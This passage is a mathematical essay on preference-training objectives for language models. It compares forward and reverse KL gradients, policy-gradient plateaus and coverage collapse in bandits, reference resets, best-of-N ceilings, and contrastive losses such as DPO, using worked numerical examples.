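How fast each divergence moves probability depends on the gradient. Give each response $j$ its own adjustable score, or logit, $f_j$, and let the policy be the softmax of the scores, $p_j=e^{f_j}/\sum_k e^{f_k}$. Raising $f_j$ changes the log-probability of response $i$ by $1-p_j$ if $i=j$ and by $-p_j$ otherwise. For forward KL, only $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$ depends on the policy, so

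$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial f_j}=-q_j+p_j\sum_i q_i=p_j-q_j.$$

For reverse KL, the probabilities themselves also appear outside the logarithm. Their derivative is $\partial p_i/\partial f_j=p_i(1-p_j)$ if $i=j$ and $-p_ip_j$ otherwise, which gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial f_j}=p_j\Big[\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}-D\Big],\qquad D=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times these derivatives. The change in each logit is

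$$\text{forward: }\ \eta\,(q_j-p_j),\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: }\ \eta\,p_j\Big[\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}+D\Big].$$

This is Lemma 6.4. The log-probability of a response changes by the same amount, plus a constant shared by all responses that keeps the total probability at one. The distillation papers *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) and *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derive the same gradients for individual tokens.

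The forward step can be written as $\eta\,p_j\,(q_j/p_j-1)$, so both steps have a factor of $p_j$. Forward KL multiplies it by a term that uses the ratio of target to policy, $q_j/p_j$, while reverse KL uses the logarithm of that ratio. For a response that is 43 times too rare, the factor multiplying $\eta\,p_j$ is about 42 for forward KL and, in the three-answer example, about 4.7 for reverse KL. The ratio is large enough to cancel the small $p_j$, but its logarithm is not.

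In the example the policy starts at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the target is the tilted target at $\beta=0.2$. The reverse KL $D$ is 0.97.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy $p$ | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Target $q$ | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Forward-KL logit step | −0.64η | +0.23η | +0.42η |
| Reverse-KL logit step | −0.25η | +0.20η | +0.05η |
| Policy after a forward step, η = 1 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.025 |
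| Policy after a reverse step, η = 1 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.013 |

Forward KL raises the short answer, which has the highest reward, almost twice as much as the medium one. Reverse KL raises the medium answer four times as much as the short one. The policy begins with nine medium answers for every short one, but the target has slightly more short answers than medium ones. The ratio of medium to short answers falls to about 7.4 to 1 after the forward step and rises to about 10.5 to 1 after the reverse step, so reverse KL moves the ratio away from the target's.

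A higher learning rate does not change this. If we raise it for reverse KL until the long answer's logit falls as much as under forward KL, the short answer's logit still rises by only 0.12η, compared with 0.42η under forward KL. Practitioners tune learning rates separately for each method, which may remove a difference in overall step size but not a difference in how a step divides its effect between responses.

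The distillation literature reaches the same conclusion about rare responses. According to *LEAF-OPD*, the direct reverse-KL gradient vanishes for a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never produces. The paper suggests this may be why forward KL worked better in its experiments when useful teacher supervision was limited to the early tokens. According to *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026), forward KL produces large corrective gradients where the student assigns too little probability. *ToDi* (2025) treats forward and reverse KL as complementary signals whose strength depends on the relative sizes of the teacher's and student's probabilities.

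### Theorem 6.5, case by case

Tajwar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reverse KL redistributes probability faster. Their Theorem 6.5 concerns how much one gradient step widens the log-probability gap between two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the log-probability of $y_1$ minus the change for $y_2$, written $\Delta^f$ for forward KL and $\Delta^r$ for reverse KL. The normalising constant cancels, so $\Delta$ is the difference between two logit steps. The theorem has three cases.

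**Equal current probability, different targets.** In case 1 the policy gives both responses the same probability $p$, but the target prefers $y_1$, so $q_1>q_2$. The theorem states that reverse KL separates them more, given that $p$ is at least some "appropriate" positive constant $\delta_1$. From the steps above,

$$\Delta^f=\eta\,(q_1-q_2),\qquad \Delta^r=\eta\,p\,(\log q_1-\log q_2).$$

Reverse KL therefore separates the pair more only if

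$$p>\frac{q_1-q_2}{\log q_1-\log q_2}.$$

The right-hand side is the logarithmic mean of the two target probabilities, and it always lies between them. The proof sets $\delta_1$ equal to this mean, so $\delta_1$ is not just a tiny number that rules out zero probability.

Take $q_1=0.6$ and $q_2=0.05$, for which the threshold is 0.22. If the policy gives both responses a probability of 0.05, reverse KL opens a gap of 0.12η and forward KL opens one of 0.55η, so the theorem's inequality fails. If both probabilities are 0.4, the reverse KL gap is 0.99η and the forward KL gap is still 0.55η, so the inequality holds. Reverse KL is then also more aggressive on each response. With a third response making up the remaining probability, reverse KL raises $y_1$ by 0.39η and lowers $y_2$ by 0.61η, while forward KL raises $y_1$ by 0.20η and lowers $y_2$ by 0.35η.

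If both responses are too rare, meaning that $p$ is below both $q_1$ and $q_2$, the condition always fails and forward KL separates them more. If both are too common, reverse KL always separates them more. For the short and medium answers in the example, the threshold is 0.37 each. Two equally likely answers at that threshold have 74% of the probability between them, nearly all that the target gives them.

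**Equal targets, different current probabilities.** In case 2 the target gives both responses the same probability $q$, both are too rare, and $y_1$ is the likelier of the two under the policy. Forward KL then favours the rarer response, because it has further to go: $\Delta^f=-\eta\,(p_1-p_2)$. The theorem states that $\Delta^r$ is larger. This is correct, and under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. The difference between the two gaps is

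$$\Delta^r-\Delta^f=\eta\,[g(p_1)-g(p_2)],\qquad g(p)=p\log\frac{q}{p}+pD+p.$$

The slope of $g$ is $\log(q/p)+D$, which is positive for every $p$ below $q$, so the inequality holds whenever $p_2<p_1\le q$. The stronger claim, that reverse KL favours the more likely response outright ($\Delta^r>0$), requires a larger gap between policy and target, and $q>e\,p_1$ is sufficient.

Suppose the target gives 0.4 to each of two good responses and 0.2 to a poor one, and the policy currently gives them 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89. Forward KL raises the logits of the good responses by $0.30\eta$ and $0.39\eta$, while reverse KL raises them by $0.25\eta$ and $0.05\eta$. So reverse KL concentrates on the good response that the policy already produces more often, which Tajwar and colleagues call mode-seeking. But after one step with $\eta=1$, the two good responses together have a probability of 0.25 under forward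 KL and 0.17 under reverse KL, so reverse KL is not faster overall.

**Two responses that are both too common.** In Case 3, the targets are again equal and $y_1$ is again likelier than $y_2$, but the policy overproduces both responses. By the theorem, reverse KL pushes $y_1$ down relative to $y_2$ more than forward KL does, provided $q$ is below $c_1p_2$ for a small enough constant $c_1$. The slope of the same function $g$ turns negative only above $p=q\,e^{D}$, so $c_1=e^{-D}$ is small enough. The condition therefore becomes stricter the further the policy is from the target. If both probabilities lie between $q$ and $q\,e^{D}$, the inequality reverses.

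With a policy of $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and a target of $(0.05,\,0.05,\,0.9)$, reverse KL lowers the first response's logit relative to the second's by 0.41η and forward KL lowers it by 0.30η, as the theorem claims. But reverse KL barely changes the second response's logit, although the policy gives that response six times its target probability. The third response has a target probability of 0.9, and reverse KL raises its logit by 0.40η, while forward KL raises it by 0.80η.

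Tajwar and colleagues add a special case in which two responses fall short of their targets by the same absolute amount. Forward KL then raises both equally, while reverse KL raises the likelier one more. Both results follow from the step formula without further conditions.

### What the theorem implies for far peaks

None of the three cases shows that reverse KL moves probability to an unlikely response faster than forward KL. The word "aggressively" in the theorem refers to gaps between pairs of responses, and a gap can widen because the worse response's probability falls while a rare good one's stays the same. Case 1 gives a faster separation of good from mediocre responses only when both already have substantial probability. Case 2 applies to rare responses, but it favors the less rare of the two.

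The theorem is therefore good support for claims about near peaks, or about later in training, when good responses have become common. On a far-peak task, it predicts that a reverse-KL trainer first raises the probability of moderately good responses that the policy already produces. In the example, these are the medium answers, which are better than the long ones, so the expected reward does rise. The step formula predicts that the probability of the reward peak itself rises slowly at first, and more slowly the rarer the peak is.

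Two assumptions limit how far either conclusion applies to language models. The analysis gives each response its own logit, but a real model shares parameters between responses, so training on medium answers might also make short ones more likely. The theorem also uses exact gradients, as if the trainer could evaluate every possible response. A real trainer has only the responses it samples, and the strongest defence of mode-seeking methods starts from this limitation.

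### Samples from the target

Forward KL is an average over responses from the tilted target $q$, which nobody can sample from before training, because producing such samples is the purpose of training. A defender of the claim can therefore reply that the large forward step of 0.42η is hypothetical, because it belongs to a method that is unavailable offline. Lemma 6.3 in Tajwar et al. supports this reply, since its proof shows that offline likelihood training fits a reweighted version of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

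How good the reply is depends on the offline method. By Lemma 6.3, each method takes forward-KL steps towards its own $\tilde\pi$, and for the three-answer example we can calculate these distributions and the resulting first steps:

| Offline method | Distribution it fits (long, medium, short) | Step for medium | Step for short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT | 0.876, 0.110, 0.014 | +0.020η | +0.004η |
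| Best-of-10 | 0.35, 0.56, 0.10 | +0.47η | +0.09η |
| RWR at $\beta=0.2$ | 0.26, 0.32, 0.43 | +0.23η | +0.42η |

These figures assume unlimited samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Pref-FT confirms the reply. It raises the short answer by 0.004η, about a tenth of the 0.05η from reverse KL, because the short answer wins some comparisons but appears in very few. The increase is small because of the target Pref-FT fits, not the direction of its divergence. Best-of-10 raises the short answer more than reverse KL does, and RWR takes the full forward-KL step to the tilted target. None of RWR's samples come from that target, but the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ correct for this.

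For RWR, the objection is about noise. Among 100 samples in exactly the reference proportions, the 90 long answers have a weight of 1 each, the nine medium ones 12.2 each, and the one short answer 148.4, or 43% of the total. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is about five. If the dataset contains no short answer, the estimated target assigns the short answer zero probability, and the forward-KL step lowers its logit by 0.01η. So minimizing forward KL to the true target offline is possible in principle but unreliable when the peak is rare.

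Short answers are just as scarce under reverse KL at the start of training, when on-policy samples still come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. On-policy sampling can gain an advantage only later, if short answers become more common in the batches. That advantage comes from the fresh samples, which a forward-KL method could also use with importance weights.

In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefits of forward KL in this way for image-generation models. They draw a group of outputs for each prompt and compare the policy's probabilities $p$ within the group with a target $q$ proportional to the exponentiated rewards, so they never need samples from the full target. In a toy experiment, ordinary reward maximisation collapsed onto a single high-reward mode even with a KL penalty, while their method covered all the high-reward clusters. They attribute this coverage to forward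 KL, since the average of $\log(q/p)$ under the target is the forward KL within the group.

The training loss, however, averages the log-ratio over outputs sampled from the policy, without weighting them by the target. Apart from the group's shared normalising constant, the update is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log(q/p)\,\nabla\log p]$, the descent direction for reverse KL. A forward-KL update would use $q/p$ in place of its logarithm. The better coverage in the toy experiment is therefore weak evidence for forward KL. It more likely comes from the term $-\log p$ in the log-ratio, which favours outputs that the policy seldom produces, together with a target that contains no factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Even this method works only if the rare output appears in the group. About 24% of groups would contain it if each had 27 outputs, as in Li and colleagues' work, and the peak had probability 0.01,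 as in the three-answer example.

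## Why policy gradients start slowly when the best response is rare

As we saw from the step formula, the first reverse KL update towards a rare response is small. Training runs for thousands of steps, so a slow start might not matter if later steps make up for it. We can see when they do in small bandit problems, where a learner picks one of several actions, or arms, and receives a reward that depends only on the arm. Each arm can represent one response to a prompt.

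### Two starts for the same bandit

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gave three arms the rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and trained a softmax policy with exact gradients, as if the learner could evaluate every arm at every step. Each step changes the logit of arm $a$ by

$$\Delta\theta_a=\eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),\qquad \bar r=\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b),$$

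which is the reverse-KL step without a KL charge. They used $\eta=0.4$ and compared two starting policies.

| | Best arm (1.0) | Second arm (0.9) | Worst arm (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Its first logit step | +0.017 | +0.003 | −0.020 |
| Second start | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Its first logit step | +0.003 | +0.015 | −0.018 |

The two policies start with almost the same reward, 0.153 and 0.149. The first is close to optimal after 100 steps, but the other takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second arm.

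In the second run, the update rule moves probability from the worst arm to both of the others for the first few dozen steps, and the best arm rises from 0.01 to about 0.03. The second arm rises much faster, and once it has most of the probability, the best arm falls back to about 0.004. The learner then has to distinguish rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 while almost never picking the best arm, and the log-odds between the two arms change by only about 0.0003 per step.

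This pull towards a suboptimal arm is sometimes called the softmax gravity well. When one arm has nearly all the probability, every logit step is tiny. The dominant arm's step is small because its reward is almost equal to the mean reward, and the other arms' steps are small because they are multiplied by $\pi(a)$, which is near zero. In another 2020 paper, cited by Huang and colleagues, Mei's group proved that the time spent near such an arm can be inversely proportional to the best arm's initial probability.

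Mei and colleagues prove that exact policy gradient converges to the optimum. Their bound on the remaining reward gap after $t$ steps is proportional to $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives the best arm during training. If $c$ is about 0.004, then $1/c^2$ is over 60,000, so the bound is uninformative for tens of thousands of steps. Starting from a uniform policy over $K$ arms guarantees $c\ge 1/K$, but language models don't start from one.

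In their analysis, adding an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probability, makes convergence exponentially fast, but it also shifts the optimum to a policy proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. The KL penalty in preference training is not a substitute for this bonus, because it pulls the policy towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, under which the best arm is rare, rather than towards equal probability for all arms.

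Cross-entropy training on the best arm avoids this slow start because its logit step is $\eta\,(q_a-p_a)$, which has no factor of the arm's own probability. From the second starting point, the best arm's first step is 0.396, more than 100 times the policy-gradient step, and its probability passes one half after eight steps. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) also points out that forward KL is convex in the logits of a softmax policy, while reverse KL generally is not. The gradient of a convex loss can't vanish where the loss is far from optimal, so training can't get stuck on a suboptimal plateau.

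The comparison makes cross-entropy look better than it is, because cross-entropy requires the learner to be told which arm is best. A learner that has only its own samples must draw that arm before it can identify it as the best.

### The expected step and the step after a draw

All the policy-gradient steps above are averages over possible draws. A real trainer samples, and what happens on a single draw is very different. If the learner draws the best arm from the second start, and uses the mean reward as its baseline, REINFORCE raises that arm's logit by

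$$0.4\times(1-0.149)\times(1-0.01)\approx 0.337.$$

This is about 99 times the expected step of 0.0034. The expected step is small because the best response is drawn only once in 100 tries, but any response that is drawn gets a large push, however rare it is. Huang and colleagues note that with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the estimated gradient is exactly zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

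Learning can start slowly because the batches never contain the best response, or because the loss gives each occurrence little weight. In the first case, a different loss on the same samples would not help. In the second, it can. Suppose a batch of 100 draws from the second start contains the best arm once. REINFORCE averages over the batch, so that draw adds about 0.0034 to the best arm's logit. Best-of-100 training discards the other 99 draws and takes the full cross-entropy step of 0.396. Both methods are equally likely to miss the best arm.

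Reward normalisation narrows this difference a little. For a 0-or-1 reward with success probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a success has a normalised reward of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, about 10 at $p=0.01$. The expected step is then roughly proportional to $\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. But normalisation only rescales the expected update, so from the second starting point the second arm still gains 4.4 times as much as the best one, and this ratio creates the gravity well.

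Because of sampling noise, a single run can do better or worse than the average. A few early draws of the best arm might move it past the second arm, and a few early draws of the second arm might do the opposite.

### Coverage collapse from a good start

In Mei and colleagues' slow run the best arm was already rare. Huang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can also get stuck when the reference policy produces the best response often. For any reward tolerance $\varepsilon$ up to $1/64$, they show that there is a bandit with a single prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a starting response coverage of at most 6, so that the best response has a probability of at least one sixth. REINFORCE then runs with exact gradients, one logit per response and a learning rate $\alpha$ of at most $1/5$. If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward from step $T$ onwards, then at some earlier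 step $t$

$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t}=\exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad T=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t}}{\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right).$$

Here $\Theta$ means "of the order of" and $\Omega$ means "at least of the order of". The best response becomes exponentially rare before the policy becomes good, which Huang and colleagues call coverage collapse. The number of steps needed to recover is at least proportional to how rare the response became. Making the target reward gap four times smaller roughly doubles the exponent. The expected reward rises throughout the collapse, so a trainer watching only the reward curve would see steady progress and then a long plateau.

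This is a near-peak task, and simple methods based on samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ handle it easily. Each draw is optimal with probability at least one sixth, so 30 draws include an optimal response at least 99.6% of the time. Guarantees for supervised training on the best samples depend on the same coverage. The theorem therefore fits the advice from Tajwar and colleagues that offline supervised methods can work well on near-peak tasks. It also complicates that advice, because on-policy training can turn a near-peak task into a far-peak one.

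A KL penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not prevent the collapse. It adds $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the reward of each response, which helps a response only once it is rarer than it was at the start. For the policy to end within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, $\beta$ must be of order $\varepsilon$. At $\beta=0.01$, a response gets a bonus of 0.1 only once it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times rarer than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a value Tajwar and colleagues used, it gets the same bonus when it is only 2.7 times rarer, but the training objective then favors a tilted target whose reward may be well below the maximum. The theorem does not apply to such a run, since the policy may never get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward.

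The theorem shows only that a bad case exists. How often the problem occurs in real training is an open question. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist with noisy gradients and more complicated models because their bandit is so simple, but they do not test this on a language model. Their analysis also treats a whole response as one unit with its own logit.

### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose moving the reference during training. Their scheme, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, repeats two steps:

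1. Make the current policy $\pi_t$ the new reference.
2. Train with a strong KL charge towards it until the policy is close to that round's target, which is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{r/\beta}$.

If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{t\,r/\beta}$, and the remaining reward gap would be at most $\beta\log\mathcal{C}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}/t$. In the three-answer example with a large $\beta$ of 1, the short answer's probability would rise in every round, from 0.01 at the start to 0.03 after one round, 0.43 after five, and 0.94 after ten. The policy after five rounds would equal the tilted target for $\beta=0.2$.

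Resets help by keeping each target close to the reference. At $\beta=1$ the short answer's target probability is only 2.5 times its starting probability, and the terms that multiply $\eta\,p_j$ in the two KL steps are 1.5 for forward KL and 0.9 for reverse KL. When training aims directly at the $\beta=0.2$ target, they are 42 and 4.7. When the target is close, the logarithm of the ratio is not much smaller than the ratio minus one, so reverse KL loses less of the signal about rare responses. Resets don't make the first gradient step larger. The KL penalty and its gradient are both zero at the reference for any $\beta$, so the first update is the plain policy-gradient step.

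The guarantee allows for imperfect rounds, but not very imperfect ones. Every round must end within

$$\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal{C}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

of its target in reverse KL, where $T$ is now the number of rounds. For a coverage of 100 and ten rounds that is about half a millionth of a nat. Under this condition the policy keeps at least half of the reference policy's probability on the best responses, for most prompts. "Most" means at least 72% of prompts with ten rounds and 82% with a thousand. By contrast, Huang and colleagues say that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per round.

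They also bound the total number of gradient steps and samples for a version of PPO with resets and no clipping. When the policy and the reward are both built linearly on fixed features, both bounds are proportional to $\mathcal{C}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ and to $1/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. So the resets can preserve a peak that sampling already reaches, but if the best response has a probability of one in a billion, the bounds are too large to be useful.

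Their experiment is a simulation with exact gradients on a modified version of the theorem's bandit. With a fixed reference, REINFORCE goes through a long reward plateau while its coverage is poor. Resetting the reference every 100 steps makes it converge faster, and its coverage keeps improving. Practical evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, two methods for training models to reason, which both reset the reference periodically. The ProRL team reported that a KL penalty towards a fixed reference can dominate the loss and slow down policy updates.

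The distinction matters for on-policy DPO, which samples from the current policy but usually keeps $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in its loss. Huang and colleagues argue that on-policy DPO is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum as KL-regularised reward maximisation with a fixed reference. This argument is incomplete because training on two losses with the same optimum can follow different paths to it. Their conclusion is still plausible, because for the squared-loss form of on-policy DPO they give, the first logit step from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $\pi(a)(r(a)-\bar r)$, as in REINFORCE.

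### Policy improvement with forward and reverse KL

This does not make forward KL the better objective in general. Chan and colleagues compared the two divergences in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many actions in sequence and estimates the long-run value $Q$ of each. They studied greedification, the step that shifts the policy towards the actions the agent currently values most. Their target is proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how spread out the target is. Unlike the tilted target, it does not include the reference policy.

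Reverse KL has the stronger guarantee. With exact values, the policy's entropy-regularised value improves if and only if the reverse KL to the target falls on average, weighted by how often the new policy visits each state. Earlier work required it to fall in every state. For a model that answers a prompt once, the result reduces to the identity behind the tilted target, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty.

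Forward KL can fall while the policy gets worse. Chan and colleagues prove this with an old policy that almost always chooses the good action and a new one that almost always chooses the bad one. For example, consider a target that gives the good action probability 0.7 and the bad action 0.3. An old policy that picks the bad action once in a billion times has a forward KL of 5.6, because it gives that action far less probability than the target does. A new policy that picks the bad action nine times out of ten has a forward KL of 1.0. Reverse KL correctly increases with this change, from 0.36 to 0.79.

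The counterexample requires an update that overshoots the target. With two actions, any small step towards the target lowers both divergences, so gradient descent on forward KL with a modest learning rate would not produce it. Chan and colleagues also prove that a large enough reduction in forward KL guarantees improvement. In their numerical checks on five-armed bandits, this condition was very conservative, and for many temperatures it required almost the largest reduction possible.

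Their experiments with continuous actions include a bandit whose reward has two narrow peaks, one of height 1 at −0.5 and one of height 1.5 at 0.5. The policy is a single bell curve, which cannot match both peaks. In this bandit and a small two-state problem, reverse KL could converge faster but sometimes ended in a suboptimal local minimum. The optimum under forward KL could be worse than under reverse KL, particularly with strong entropy regularisation. In a maze with continuous actions and a neural-network policy, forward KL explored more because it kept the policy's variance higher.

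When a peak is far away, extra exploration gives the learner more chances to find it but makes the final policy more diffuse. This trade-off may apply much less to language models, because they choose among discrete tokens. Chan and colleagues found no significant differences between the two divergences with discrete actions or on a set of standard benchmark problems. They suggest that the target distributions in those benchmarks mostly have a single peak.

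### When on-policy sampling reaches a far peak

In the bandits above, an intermediate response can only compete with the best one for probability, but in a language model it can also help the policy learn the best one, because responses share parameters.

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls length in the three-answer example, so that the probabilities of the long, medium and short answers are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $1$, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$. At $\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$, about 60% of the expected gradient on $\theta$ comes from draws of the medium answer and 30% from draws of the short one. A batch with no short answers still makes them more likely, and it raises the short answer's log-odds against the long answer by twice as much as the medium answer's.

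Sharing a parameter across answers can make a peak reachable that would otherwise take impractically long to find. Suppose the short answer has probability one in a billion and the medium answer has probability 0.09. With a separate logit for each answer, the policy first concentrates on the medium answer, and exact policy gradient then needs well over 100 million steps at $\eta=1$ to reach the short one. With the shared parameter, the policy also concentrates on the medium answer for a while, but even at the flattest point of the plateau about one answer in 3,000 is short and another one in 3,000 is long. Both contribute to the gradient that moves the parameter toward the short answer. The plateau lasts roughly 10,000 steps, which is long but feasible.

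This works in the example because the policy already produces the intermediate answers, they earn more than the typical answer, and raising their probability also raises that of the best answer. If the intermediate answers do not earn more than the typical one, sharing parameters can do harm. Suppose the rewards for long, medium and short are 0.5, 0 and 1, and the probabilities are again 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The expected gradient on $\theta$ is then negative, which makes the short answer less likely even though it is the best and appears about once in every 100 draws.

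A reward that only marks the final answer right or wrong gives no credit for partial progress, so the model needs another source of intermediate steps, such as easier prompts. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work on multi-step reasoning in which training only on long problems produces exponentially small policy-gradient signals, while training on a mixture of difficulties lets the model progress from easier problems to harder ones. They also cite an analysis that treats reasoning as tree search, in which the number of queries grows exponentially with the tree's depth without hints but only polynomially with them.

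## What pushing down rejected responses adds to likelihood training

Offline likelihood training can raise a response's probability above its value under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by only a limited factor. Adding a negative gradient on rejected responses removes that limit, but the probability they lose does not always go to the preferred responses.

### The N-fold ceiling

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities of the policy that best-of-N training imitates. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one draw from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner is $y$ when all $N$ draws score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower, so

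$$\pi^{(N)}(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N.$$

If no two responses tie, $F(y)-F^-(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and factoring the difference of powers gives

$$\pi^{(N)}(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}F(y)^k\,F^-(y)^{N-1-k}\;\le\;N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

because none of the $N$ terms exceeds one. Even a policy that fits the selected responses perfectly can't beat this ceiling.

| Three-answer example | Long | Medium | Short | KL from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
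|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.096 | 0.90 nats |
| Best-of-10, second round | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 3.14 nats |
| Target at $\beta=0.2$ | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.67 nats |

One round of best-of-10 raises the short answer from 1% to 9.6%, close to the maximum tenfold increase but far below the 43% in the tilted target. If the trainer then draws ten new responses from the updated policy, $F$ is raised to the tenth power again. Two perfectly fitted rounds of best-of-10 are therefore equivalent to best-of-100, using 20 draws per prompt instead of 100. The short answer reaches 63% without any negative gradient. It overshoots the target because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards and ignores their size, which is also why long answers almost disappear.

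There is a ceiling on the total movement too. Beirami and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 1.40 nats for $N=10$. The target in the example is 1.67 nats away, so best-of-10 could not match it whatever the rewards were. Earlier papers had used the right-hand side as the exact KL. Beirami and colleagues refute this with a coin flip between a good and a bad response, where the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$ while the formula grows without limit. For long text, where any single response is very improbable, the formula is close to exact as long as $N$ is not too large. A shift of 10 nats then takes an $N$ of about 60,000, so large moves in a single round are expensive.

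Using the size of the rewards helps only when $N$ is large enough. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a variant that approaches the tilted target as $n$ grows, with a remaining KL of order $1/n$. In the example, the bound is 0.17 nats at $n=100$ but 1.04 nats at $n=10$, which is uninformative. The $n$-fold ceiling still applies because no selection rule can pick an answer that was not drawn.

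### The same first step, but no stopping point

Pref-FT is at best a best-of-2 method, which is where its limit of a doubling comes from. Comparing it with a contrastive loss on the same pairs isolates what the push-down contributes. Give each response its own logit again, and let $W_j$ and $L_j$ be the shares of pairs that response $j$ wins and loses. The average logit steps are

$$\text{Pref-FT: }\ \eta\,(W_j-p_j),\qquad\qquad \text{contrastive: }\ \eta\,c\,(W_j-L_j),$$

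where $c$ is a weight that depends on the loss. The contrastive step contains no $p_j$ because the normalising terms of the winner and the loser cancel.

When both responses in each pair come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average of $W_j$ and $L_j$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)$, so $W_j-L_j=2(W_j-\pi_{\text{ref}}(j))$. At the start of training $p=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the contrastive step is exactly $2c$ times the Pref-FT step. The two steps differ only in size, which a different learning rate would correct. In the example, both raise the medium answer's logit about 4.5 times as much as the short one's. So offline contrastive training on such pairs favors the second-best answer early on, just as a policy gradient does.

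After that, the two steps differ. The Pref-FT step shrinks as the policy approaches the winners' frequencies and stops there, leaving the short answer at 1.4%. The contrastive step continues until the gap between winner and loser reaches the size set by the loss. If the data contain many labels for the same two answers, DPO stops when its implied preference matches the observed proportion. For short against long at $\beta=0.2$, this happens at a gap of 5 nats, the same as in the tilted target. But with long responses, most pairs occur once and have a single label, so DPO has no stopping point. IPO's fixed margin is 10 nats at the $\tau=0.05$ that Tajwar and colleagues used in their bandit experiments, enough to make the winner 22,000 times likelier relative to the loser.

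Their measurements on held-out pairs agree. DPO widened the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses more than Pref-FT did on the two length tasks with far peaks and on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, two datasets of preferences over answers to general instructions, where it also gained more reward. Under Pref-FT, the gap largely converged to zero.

However, a wide gap between the preferred and rejected responses doesn't make the preferred one likely. If training only pushed down the long answer, the short one could never exceed 10% probability, because the medium answer would take the other 90%.

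### Lemma 6.2

Tajwar and colleagues' theoretical case for the negative gradient is their Lemma 6.2. It covers updates of the form

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[c_1\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-c_2\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

with non-negative weights $c_1$ and $c_2$. Setting $c_2=0$ gives weighted likelihood training. The lemma states that for every model there exists an appropriate dataset of winners and losers for which the average gap $\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$ after the update is at least as large with $c_2>0$ as with $c_2=0$.

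The proof is short. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. To first order, the push-down changes the gap by an extra

$$\eta\,c_2\big(\|g_l\|^2-g_l\cdot g_w\big).$$

(The paper puts $c_1$ in front of the first term, apparently by mistake.) If we average over losers drawn from the policy, the dot product vanishes because the average of $g_l$ is zero, and the squared length remains positive. At least one loser must therefore make the expression non-negative.

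This result is weak because it does not identify the suitable loser or show that real preference data contain it. It also concerns only the gap between winner and loser, which a contrastive loss widens by construction. With separate logits, the expression in brackets equals $1-p_l+p_w$, which is positive for every loser. The lemma then holds for any dataset, but it does not establish whether the winner becomes more likely.

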